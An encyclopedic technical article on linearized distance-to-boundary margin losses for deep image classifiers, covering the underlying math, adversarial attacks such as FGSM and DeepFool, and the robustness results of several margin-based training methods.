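# Linearized distance-to-boundary losses for deep classifiers

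## What is an input's distance to the decision boundary?

A linearized distance-to-boundary loss is a training objective for neural-network classifiers that pushes the network's decision boundary away from the training examples. An example's distance to that boundary is the size of the smallest change to it that would make the network give a different answer. Computing this distance exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the losses use an estimate that needs only the network's outputs and their gradient. The idea comes from the support vector machine, a linear classifier of the 1990s whose distances have a simple formula. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) gave it a general form for deep networks, with the distance measured at the input or at any hidden layer.

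Most experiments in this area use two collections of small labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each collection includes 10,000 test images.

### Logits, gaps and boundaries

A classifier for n classes takes an input x and returns one raw score per class. These scores are called logits and written $z_1(x), \dots, z_n(x)$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

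The logit gap is the true class's logit minus another class's logit at the same input. Suppose a picture of a 7 gets a logit of 9 for "7" and 6 for "1", with everything else lower. The gap over "1" is then 3, and it is positive because the true class wins. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. The input margin is the length of the shortest step from x to that set. For a correctly classified input with true class y, this is

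$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad z_y(x+\delta) = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x+\delta).$$

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) defines the margin this way. Elsayed and colleagues instead define one distance for each pair of classes, the shortest step to a tie between those two logits, regardless of the other logits' values. For a correctly classified input, the smallest of the true class's pairwise distances equals the input margin. Suppose the input is a correctly classified "7", and its nearest tie between "7" and "1" is at a point where "9" scores higher than both. The logit for "9" must begin to exceed the logit for "7" somewhere on the straight path to that point, so a tie between "7" and "9" is closer.

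### Measuring a change to an image

The margin depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the length of a change to the input. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the l2 norm is the straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.

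For images, the coordinates are pixel intensities. An 8-bit image stores each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore allows all the intensities to change at once, each by at most 8 of the original 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

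A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 intensities. Changing every intensity by 8/255 gives a change with an l-infinity norm of 0.031, an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of about 96. Changing only one intensity, from 0 to 1, gives a change with length 1 in all three norms. This second change is about 32 times larger than the first in l-infinity but about 96 times smaller in l1. A classifier can therefore have a large margin in one norm and a small margin in another. Most work on robustness uses l-infinity by convention.

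### The linear case

With two classes and linear logits, the gap between them is itself linear, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and the boundary is a flat surface. The l2 distance from x to it is

$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the point x = (3, 4), the gap is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the l2 distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The l-infinity distance is 20/7, or about 2.9, because both coordinates can change by the full amount at once. The l1 distance is 20/4 = 5, and the shortest path changes only the second coordinate.

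The support vector machine picks the w and b that maximize the smallest such distance over the training set. Because (w, b) and (10w, 10b) describe the same boundary, the method fixes the scale by requiring |w · x + b| to be at least 1 at every training point, with equality at the nearest ones, the support vectors. The smallest distance is then $1/\|w\|_2$, so maximizing it means minimizing the length of w. Elsayed and colleagues show that their deep-network formulation reduces to this when the classifier is linear.

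### Why a large logit gap is not a large distance

A deep network's logits can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying them all by ten makes every gap ten times larger but doesn't change any input's label or move the boundary. In the example above, the gap would rise from 20 to 200 and the distance would stay at 4.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the gap. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, and with two classes it equals $\ln(1 + e^{-g})$ for a gap of $g$. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and about two billionths at a gap of 20. A network that already classifies its training data correctly can therefore lower its loss almost to zero by scaling up its outputs, without moving any input further from the boundary.

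Even when a nonlinear network's overall scale is fixed, the gap between two class scores can shrink at different rates in different places, so the gap alone doesn't determine the distance to the boundary. A gap of 10 that shrinks by 100 per unit of distance closes after 0.1 units, while a gap of 1 that shrinks by 0.5 per unit closes after 2 units. The linearized losses therefore divide the gap by its local rate of change.

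### Why the exact distance is out of reach

The constraint in the definition of d(x) depends on the whole network. In most image classifiers the nonlinear units are ReLUs, which pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Within a region of inputs where the same ReLUs are on, the network is linear and the nearest tie is easy to find. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver that treats the cases one by one may have to split a network with n ReLUs into $2^n$ subproblems.

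Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer. They trace the difficulty to the ReLUs' on-off choices, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Similarly, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that for networks with only linear units, every verification problem that earlier work had classified is easy.

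Even approximating the distance can be computationally hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of roughly ln n of the true l1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network might be easier to handle. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness to networks with randomly perturbed weights, but notes that the result does not predict how long a verifier will run on networks trained on real data. Still, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the practical limit of mixed-integer and semidefinite formulations at a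 few thousand ReLUs.

Training greatly multiplies the computation, because the loss requires a distance for every example at every step. Elsayed and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 50,000 steps on batches of 128 images, which amounts to 6.4 million distance evaluations. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues, can take a few hours to verify a network with 300 hidden neurons at one data point. At two hours each, 6.4 million evaluations would take more than 1,400 years.

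### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the classifier err, often too slightly for a person to notice. The smallest alteration that changes the predicted class is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its size is the input margin. Every successful attack on a correctly classified input therefore gives an upper bound on the margin. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded. Ruling out every perturbation up to some size requires a proof, called a certificate.

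Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input once, then moves every intensity by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Evidently, a single step from an ordinary image can produce a large logit gap in favour of the wrong class.

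FGSM is fast but crude, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it was not designed to find minimal perturbations. Iterated FGSM takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to keep the total change within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, but it usually starts from a random point inside the permitted region.

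AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks. Brooks and colleagues list them as two refined versions of PGD; FAB, which searches for a nearby boundary point; and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. Researchers use AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation limit.

The standard defence is adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replace the training inputs with versions that an attack has perturbed to raise the loss, and update the weights to lower the loss on these versions.

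Some defences appear to work only because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become uninformative for finding adversarial examples that still exist nearby. One symptom is that the network withstands attacks that use its own gradients (white-box attacks) better than attacks prepared without access to them (black-box attacks). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples. Gradient masking is a particular concern for losses that contain an input gradient, because training acts directly on the gradient that most attacks use.

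### What ordinary training does to the margin

Cross-entropy training does enlarge a different kind of margin in homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) divided the smallest logit gap on the training set by the L-th power of the weights' l2 norm, so that rescaling the weights doesn't change the margin. They proved that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. They also proved that any direction in which the weights then settle satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the normalized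 margin.

The normalized margin measures gaps between class scores relative to the size of the weights, while the input margin is a distance between images. Dividing the normalized margin by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input, gives a lower bound on the l2 input margin, but the true distance may be far larger. Lyu and Li nevertheless observed noticeable gains in l2 robustness when they trained for longer.

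Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that a network can maximize the normalized margin and still leave its training inputs close to the decision boundary. They considered two-layer ReLU networks and nearly orthogonal training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, with about as many examples as dimensions. Some network of this type classifies all the examples correctly and keeps each one at a distance of order √d from the boundary. Yet in every network that meets the conditions for a maximal normalized margin, a perturbation whose size does not grow with d flips the label, and the same perturbation, up to sign, works for every example. The theorem applies only to training sets that are small relative to the dimension, which excludes CIFAR-10 with its 50,000 training images. In experiments with much larger training sets, however,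 the same perturbation changed almost all the labels.

Even where the two margins agree, gradient descent can be extremely slow to approach the best boundary. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network of two neurons with training points at −1 and 1, where the best boundary lies at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but from almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps.

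All of these results concern plain gradient descent or its continuous-time limit, but many practitioners train with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that Adam's behaviour depends on the learning-rate schedule. They prove that, for deep linear networks with more than two layers trained at a constant learning rate, no single norm of the weights defines a margin that Adam maximizes in every run. Adam instead maximizes a margin whose weighting varies from run to run.

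## How does a gradient turn a logit gap into a distance?

For a linear classifier, the l2 distance to the boundary is the logit gap divided by the length of w, the gradient of the gap with respect to the input. The linearized margin uses the same formula for a deep network, replacing w with the gradient of the gap at the input.

### Replacing the gap by its tangent

Let $g(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$ be the logit gap between the true class y and one other class j. For a small step δ,

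$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the gap changes with each coordinate of the input, and one backward pass through the network computes it. The right-hand side is the tangent of g at x, the linear function with the same value and slope at that point. Unlike the shortest step that brings g itself to zero, the shortest step that brings the tangent to zero is easy to find:

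$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta = -g(x).$$

Here p names the norm for the step. Hölder's inequality limits how much a step of a given length can change a linear function. For any vectors a and δ,

$$|a \cdot \delta| \le \|a\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \quad \text{where} \quad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. When a = ∇g(x), the left-hand side equals |g(x)| for any step that brings the linear approximation of g to zero. The step's length must therefore be at least |g(x)| divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

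This gives a lower limit on the length, and it remains to find a step that reaches it. For l2, l-infinity and every norm between them, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\delta^* = -\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_q^q} \; \mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x)) \odot |\nabla g(x)|^{q-1},$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For l1, the best step changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute derivative. The shortest step to a tie with class j therefore has the estimated length

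$$\tilde{d}_j(x) = \frac{|z_y(x) - z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

Without the absolute value, the ratio is the linearized margin for class j. It is negative when j has a higher logit than the true class, and its size is then the estimated distance back to the boundary.

Elsayed and colleagues prove the same result directly from the definition of the dual norm, which for a vector a is the largest value of a · v over all vectors v of length at most 1. By this definition, the dual norm of the gradient is the most that a step of length 1 can reduce the tangent's gap, so dividing the gap by it gives the length of the shortest step that closes the gap. The argument works for any norm, including the weighted norms that Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* for cases where some input features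 are harder to change than others.

### The same gap in three norms

Suppose an input has two coordinates, and the logit gap there is 2 with a gradient of (3, −4). Raising the first coordinate widens the gap, and raising the second narrows it.

| Norm for the step | Dual norm of the gradient | Estimated distance | Shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2: 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| l-infinity | l1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) |
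| l1 | l-infinity: 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

Each step lowers the tangent by exactly 2. The l2 step, for instance, changes it by 3 × (−0.24) − 4 × 0.32 = −2.

The l-infinity step moves every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. With two classes, an FGSM step has the same direction, because cross-entropy then depends only on the logit gap. FGSM fixes the step size in advance, whereas the linearized margin is the step size at which the linear approximation of the gap reaches zero.

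The choice of norm matters far more for images. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a gap of 1 at some image, and each of the 3,072 derivatives has an absolute value of 0.01. Changing one intensity from 0 to 1 changes the linear estimate of the gap by only 0.01. But the l1 norm of the gradient is 30.7, so the estimated l-infinity distance is 1/30.7 = 0.033, or about 8/255. The estimated l2 distance is 1.8. Many small effects add up when all the intensities change together, which is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks in high dimensions.

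The formula leaves out the limits on intensities, which must stay between 0 and 1. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the second coordinate is already 0.8. The l1 step would raise it to 1.3. It can rise by only 0.2, which closes 0.8 of the gap, so the first coordinate must fall by 0.4 to close the other 1.2. The total length is then 0.6 instead of 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, solve the tangent problem with these limits included, in time proportional to d log d for d coordinates. The limits can only lengthen the shortest step, so leaving them out can only underestimate its length.

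### Exact for linear classifiers, unchanged by rescaling

If the logits are linear, the gap equals its linear approximation, so the formula gives the exact distance to a tie with class j. For a deep network, the formula gives an estimate, which curvature can make too large or too small.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the gap and its gradient by that constant, so the ratio stays the same. Adding the same function of x to every logit also doesn't change the ratio, because the function cancels in the difference.

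Neither the exactness nor the invariance to rescaling survives if the formula uses softmax probabilities instead of logits. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, linearized the probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(g/2), and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sech}^2(g/2)\,\|\nabla g\|_q} = \frac{\sinh(g)}{\|\nabla g\|_q}.$$

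The numerator is now sinh(g), which grows exponentially. For the input with a gap of 2 and a gradient of (3, −4), the l2 estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.73. Multiplying the logits by ten raises it to about 4.9 million, although the boundary hasn't moved. This happens because of saturation. A confident network's probabilities barely change when the input changes slightly, so their gradient is tiny and the estimated distance is large.

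Using probabilities instead of logits did little harm to the training method of Huang and colleagues, because they used only the direction of the step and rescaled the step to a fixed length. With two classes, that direction is the same for probabilities and logits. A loss that uses the estimated distance itself needs the logits.

### The runner-up may not be the nearest class

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own gap and its own gradient. Suppose the true class is A. Class B has the second-highest logit, with a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 10. Class C scores lower, with a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 30. The estimated distances are

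$$\tilde{d}_B = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2, \qquad \tilde{d}_C = \frac{3}{30} = 0.1.$$

Class C is nearer despite its lower score, because its gap is only one and a half times as large and closes three times as fast. The runner-up is certain to be the nearest class only when no other class's gap has a larger gradient norm.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the input as enclosed in a convex polyhedron whose faces are flat boundaries, one for each wrong class. The shortest way out is through the nearest face, so their method takes the smallest ratio across the wrong classes. Huang and colleagues also take the minimum over classes, and prove that the corresponding step is the shortest that changes the linearized network's label.

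A method that checks only the highest-scoring wrong class can overestimate this minimum but never underestimate it. In the example, it would report 0.2, twice the correct minimum. A training loss that used this estimate and penalized distances below 0.15 would give this input no penalty, even though the boundary with class C is only 0.1 away.

Checking every class requires a gradient for each, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Elsayed and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only the wrong classes with the highest logits. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they included all nine wrong classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used only one, and they report that adding more increased computation without improving performance. This suggests that the wrong class with the highest logit was good enough for training on ImageNet, but it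 doesn't show that this class was usually the nearest.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, avoid choosing a class. They consider the Jacobian J, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the logits, and show that for l2

$$\min_{j \ne y} \tilde{d}_j(x) \ge \frac{\min_{j \neq y} |z_y(x) - z_j(x)|}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F},$$

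where the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The right-hand side combines the smallest gap with a norm at least as large as the steepest gradient requires, even if these belong to different classes. In the three-class example it is at most 2/30, or 0.067, compared with a minimum of 0.1. It is also a lower bound on the estimate, not on the true distance.

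### Who used the formula, and for what

Computer-vision researchers used this ratio before it was applied to deep learning. They often describe a curve by an equation f(x, y) = 0 and need to know how far measured points lie from it. Like a logit gap, the value of f depends on an arbitrary scale, so it is a poor measure of distance. Fisher (2000), in *Approximated Euclidean Distance*, credits Taubin with showing that the first-order estimate, |f| divided by the length of its gradient, can be used in place of the exact distance. Taubin (1991), in *Estimation of planar curves, surfaces, and nonplanar space curves*, wanted to fit curves and surfaces to image data to recognize objects, locate them and divide them into parts.

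The circle of radius 1 is the set of points where f = x² + y² − 1 is zero. At the point (2, 0), f is 3 and its gradient has length 4, so the estimated distance |f|/‖∇f‖ is 0.75, while the true distance is 1. At the centre the gradient is zero, so the estimate is undefined, and Fisher advises deleting data points near the centre. Comparisons with exact distances later led Taubin to replace the simple ratio with a more complex approximation in *An Improved Algorithm for Algebraic Curve and Surface Fitting*.

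Deep learning researchers first used the formula to construct adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues needed a fast way to find them during training, because their method updates the network on perturbed inputs at every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to measure robustness, and repeated the linearization from each new point until the label changed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the l2 norm of their perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's norm. The average for FGSM was 12%, with its step size set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

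Kulynych and colleagues used the ratio to guide a search for the series of changes that would let an automated Twitter account evade a bot detector with the least effort. Their search algorithm, A*, explores the most promising changes first. It is guaranteed to find the best series only if it never overestimates the remaining effort. The linearized distance can be an overestimate when the detector is nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Still, in their test on a nonlinear support vector machine, the search found the best series every time.

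Hein and Andriushchenko obtained a guarantee by dividing the gap by the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input.

Other researchers wanted to train networks with larger margins. In *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, Matyasko and Chau (2017) extended the support vector machine's objective to deep networks to improve robustness and reduce overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They objected that training on adversarial examples doesn't prepare a network for an adversary who changes methods. Jakubovitz and Giryes used the formula from *DeepFool* to justify a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, which they applied in a second phase after ordinary training. Cross-entropy raises the numerator of their bound, and the penalty lowers the denominator.

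Elsayed and colleagues put the ratio itself into the loss. They note that Huang and colleagues had derived it independently, and that Hein and Andriushchenko, and Matyasko and Chau, used similar linearizations. They wanted a general-purpose loss that would also help networks learn from mislabeled data and small training sets.

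## How is the estimate built into a training loss?

The loss of Elsayed and colleagues penalizes a training example whose linearized margin is below a chosen threshold γ. For the true class y and a wrong class j, the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\; \gamma - m_j(x)\}, \quad \text{where} \quad m_j(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{c + \|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

Apart from the small positive constant c, $m_j$ is the linearized margin. The penalty is a hinge that falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches γ. The support vector machine uses a similar hinge, but its threshold applies to the gap rather than to a distance.

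Suppose γ is 0.25. A correctly classified input with a margin of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.05, and one with a margin of 0.3 has none. If a misclassified input lies an estimated 0.1 from the boundary, its margin is −0.1 and its penalty is 0.35, which is the 0.1 to the boundary plus the 0.25 required beyond it.

Some other margin losses leave out misclassified inputs. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, explain that the margin of such an input is not well defined, but that leaving these inputs out makes little difference when a network can fit nearly all its training data.

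### Combining the wrong classes

Each wrong class has its own penalty, and Elsayed and colleagues take either the maximum or the sum of these penalties. In the earlier three-class example, the estimated distances were 0.2 for class B and 0.1 for class C. With γ = 0.25, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.15, so the maximum is 0.15 and the sum is 0.20. The maximum depends only on the nearest boundary, while the sum includes every boundary closer than γ and so gives more weight to an input with several boundaries nearby.

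The two options are the same when the loss includes only one wrong class, as on ImageNet, but differ when it includes all nine, as on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To save computation, Brooks and colleagues later used only the highest-scoring wrong class on CIFAR-10 as well.

### Small gradients and the added cross-entropy

A ReLU network can be almost flat around an input, which makes the denominator tiny. The constant c prevents division by zero, but the ratio can still be very large. For example, a misclassified input with a gap of −1 and a gradient norm of 0.001 has an estimated distance of about 1,000 from the boundary. Its penalty would dominate the loss for a batch in which the other penalties are below 1.

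Elsayed and colleagues therefore clip the loss at a maximum value, which they found made training more stable. Above that value the penalty is constant, so the example no longer affects the weights through this term. Correctly classified inputs need no clipping because a very large positive margin already brings the penalty to zero.

The full loss adds ordinary cross-entropy. With a weight λ on the margin term, and A standing for the maximum or the sum over wrong classes, it is

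$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathop{A}_{j \neq y_i} \max\{0,\; \gamma - m_j(x_i)\}.$$

Elsayed and colleagues observed that combining cross-entropy with the margin term made training easier and faster. One likely reason is that cross-entropy still acts on the misclassified examples that clipping removes from the margin term. Cross-entropy also depends on the overall scale of the logits, which the ratio does not.

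### One training step

For a batch of N examples, a step with the margin at the input works as follows:

1. Run the batch through the network to get the logits.
2. For each example, select the wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. For each selected class, compute the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the input, and take its dual norm.
4. Divide each gap by its norm plus c, apply the hinge and the clipping, and combine the results over classes and examples.
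5. Add the cross-entropy, compute the gradient of the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

In step 5, Elsayed and colleagues treat the norm from step 3 as a constant (a stop-gradient). The update therefore ignores how the weights affect the norm, though the norm is recomputed at the next training step. Otherwise, training would need mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. To apply the same penalty at a hidden layer, they take the gradient in step 3 with respect to that layer's activations.

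With these savings, training took 20 to 60% more wall-clock time than with cross-entropy alone. Classifying a new image takes no extra time, because only training uses the margin.

An ordinary training step takes about as many operations as three forward passes, and each extra input gradient adds about as many as one more forward pass. Using one wrong class would therefore add about 33% to the operations in a step, and using nine would add about 300%. The reported range fits one wrong class much better than nine, unless the processor had enough spare capacity to compute several gradients at once.

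### Thresholds in the thousands

A hinge normally adds no loss for examples that are already far enough from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, however, Elsayed and colleagues used thresholds of 5,000 to 20,000, far above the mean estimated distance at the input, which was about 100. That mean was about 70 for a network trained with cross-entropy.

Distances can't be negative, so if their mean is 100, at most 2% of them can exceed 5,000, and at most 0.5% can exceed 20,000. The published figures therefore suggest that the hinge at the input layer was rarely zero, though Elsayed and colleagues don't report this.

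The size of the images supports the same conclusion. If intensities run from 0 to 255, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are about 14,100 apart in l2. No image can have a larger l2 margin than that, unless the network gives every possible image the same label. The true distance could then not reach a threshold of 20,000, although the linear estimate could exceed it.

While the hinge is active, the penalty is γ minus the margin. Raising γ from 5,000 to 20,000 adds 15,000 to the penalty but, clipping aside, doesn't change the weight updates. The loss then increases the average margin, pushing an example at an estimated distance of 500 as well as one at 5. The push is somewhat stronger for distant examples because, with the denominator held constant, each gap is weighted by one over its gradient norm. Of two examples with the same gap, the one farther from the boundary therefore gets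 the larger weight. In a support vector machine, by contrast, only the nearest points determine the boundary.

Guo and Zhang report that a regularizer that averages the margins gives poor accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because a few extremely robust examples dominate the average. They suggest using a nonlinear function that gives small margins more weight. Penalizing only the smallest margin in each batch may make training slow, because each step then improves at most one example's margin.

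The added cross-entropy may partly make up for the missing cutoff. With two classes, the size of its gradient with respect to the gap $g$ is proportional to $1/(1+e^{g})$, which is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Cross-entropy therefore acts mainly on misclassified and uncertain examples, while the margin term keeps acting on the rest.

### Matyasko and Chau's worst-case objective

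The loss that Matyasko and Chau proposed in 2017 starts from the damage a perturbation can do. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, describe it as equivalent to robust optimization with a margin loss. Robust optimization looks for the weights W that give the lowest loss when every input suffers its worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{\|r_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x_i + r_i), y_i).$$

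A sketch with two classes shows how this relates to the linearized margin. Let L be the hinge max{0, 1 − g}, where g is the logit gap, and replace g by its tangent. By Hölder's inequality, a step of length ε can lower the tangent by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - g(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla g(x)\|_q\}.$$

Here the gradient norm is a separate term instead of a denominator. For the earlier input with a gap of 2 and a gradient of (3, −4), the loss at ε = 0.3 in l2 is 1 − 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.5. The loss is positive even though the linearized margin, 0.4, is larger than 0.3, because the hinge also requires a gap of at least 1 after the perturbation. Doubling all the logits would bring the loss to zero without moving the boundary. But if the linearized margin were below ε, no rescaling of the logits would bring the loss to zero.

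The 2017 method also differs from the one-step loss in that its weight updates keep the information about how the adversarial perturbation depends on the weights, as aam-at points out in *Margin Maximization for Robust Classification*, the method's reference code. Elsayed and colleagues discard this information with a stop-gradient.

Matyasko and Chau tested the l2 version on MNIST with a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,200 units and the small convolutional network LeNet-5. They attacked both networks with DeepFool and the l2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which look for small perturbations, and divided the l2 norm of each perturbation by the norm of the image. The table gives the test-set averages from ten training runs.

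| Network | Training | Test error | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No defence | 1.46% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Fully connected | FGSM examples | 0.90% | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Fully connected | Margin loss | 0.84% | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| LeNet-5 | No defence | 0.64% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| LeNet-5 | FGSM examples | 0.55% | 21.5% | 19.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Margin loss | 0.54% | 24.8% | 22.5% |

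The margin loss increased the perturbation needed to fool the networks by 50 to 100% and reduced the test error. Its advantage over adversarial training is smaller, and the comparison somewhat favours the margin loss because both attacks measure perturbations in l2, the norm it was designed for, whereas the FGSM used in adversarial training limits the l-infinity norm. The Carlini–Wagner figures are lower in every row, so DeepFool overestimated the average distance to the boundary, by 14% for the fully connected network with the margin loss.

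Matyasko and Chau also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label perturbed digits. The attack continued past the decision boundary until the network was as confident in the wrong class as it had originally been in the right one. Workers chose the attack's target class for 2.5% of the images with the undefended LeNet-5, 19% after adversarial training, and 82% with the margin loss. To fool the margin-trained network with high confidence, the attack usually had to change the digit enough to change people's answers too.

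### Shrinking the gradient without dividing by it

To shrink the gradients, Jakubovitz and Giryes add their Jacobian penalty to cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \|J(x_i)\|_F^2},$$

where J is the Jacobian of the logits. There is no threshold, no choice of wrong class and no danger of dividing by a small number. But the penalty depends on the scale of the logits: halving them all halves it, while every input stays equally far from the boundary. Only cross-entropy resists this shortcut.

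The method also needs the mixed second derivatives that Elsayed and colleagues avoid. Jakubovitz and Giryes limit the extra computation by adding the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training. On MNIST, this also worked slightly better than using the penalty from the start. Accuracy was 98.44% instead of 98.35%, and the average DeepFool perturbation was 34.2% of the image's norm instead of 32.9%.

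The table shows the method's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 before and after the second phase. CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, sorted into 100 classes.

| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | DeepFool before | DeepFool after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.08% | 98.44% | 20.7% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.79% | 89.16% | 1.21% | 3.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.64% | 59.20% | 0.61% | 1.55% |

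On MNIST the perturbation grew by a factor of 1.7, which is within the range Matyasko and Chau found for their margin loss. The absolute figures are hard to compare because the undefended networks already differed. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation grew by a factor of 2.8 but was still only about 3% of the image's norm.

The gradients shrank much more than the distances grew. On MNIST, the average Frobenius norm fell by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315. If the logit gaps had stayed the same, the lower bound from the previous section would have risen by that factor. The gaps probably shrank too, which would happen if the network lowered the penalty partly by scaling down its logits.

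A stronger penalty helps only up to a point. On MNIST, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the accuracy to 95.24% and slightly reduced the DeepFool perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation peaked at 4.83% with λ = 2, where the accuracy was 86.30%. Both the perturbation and the accuracy were lower at λ = 5.

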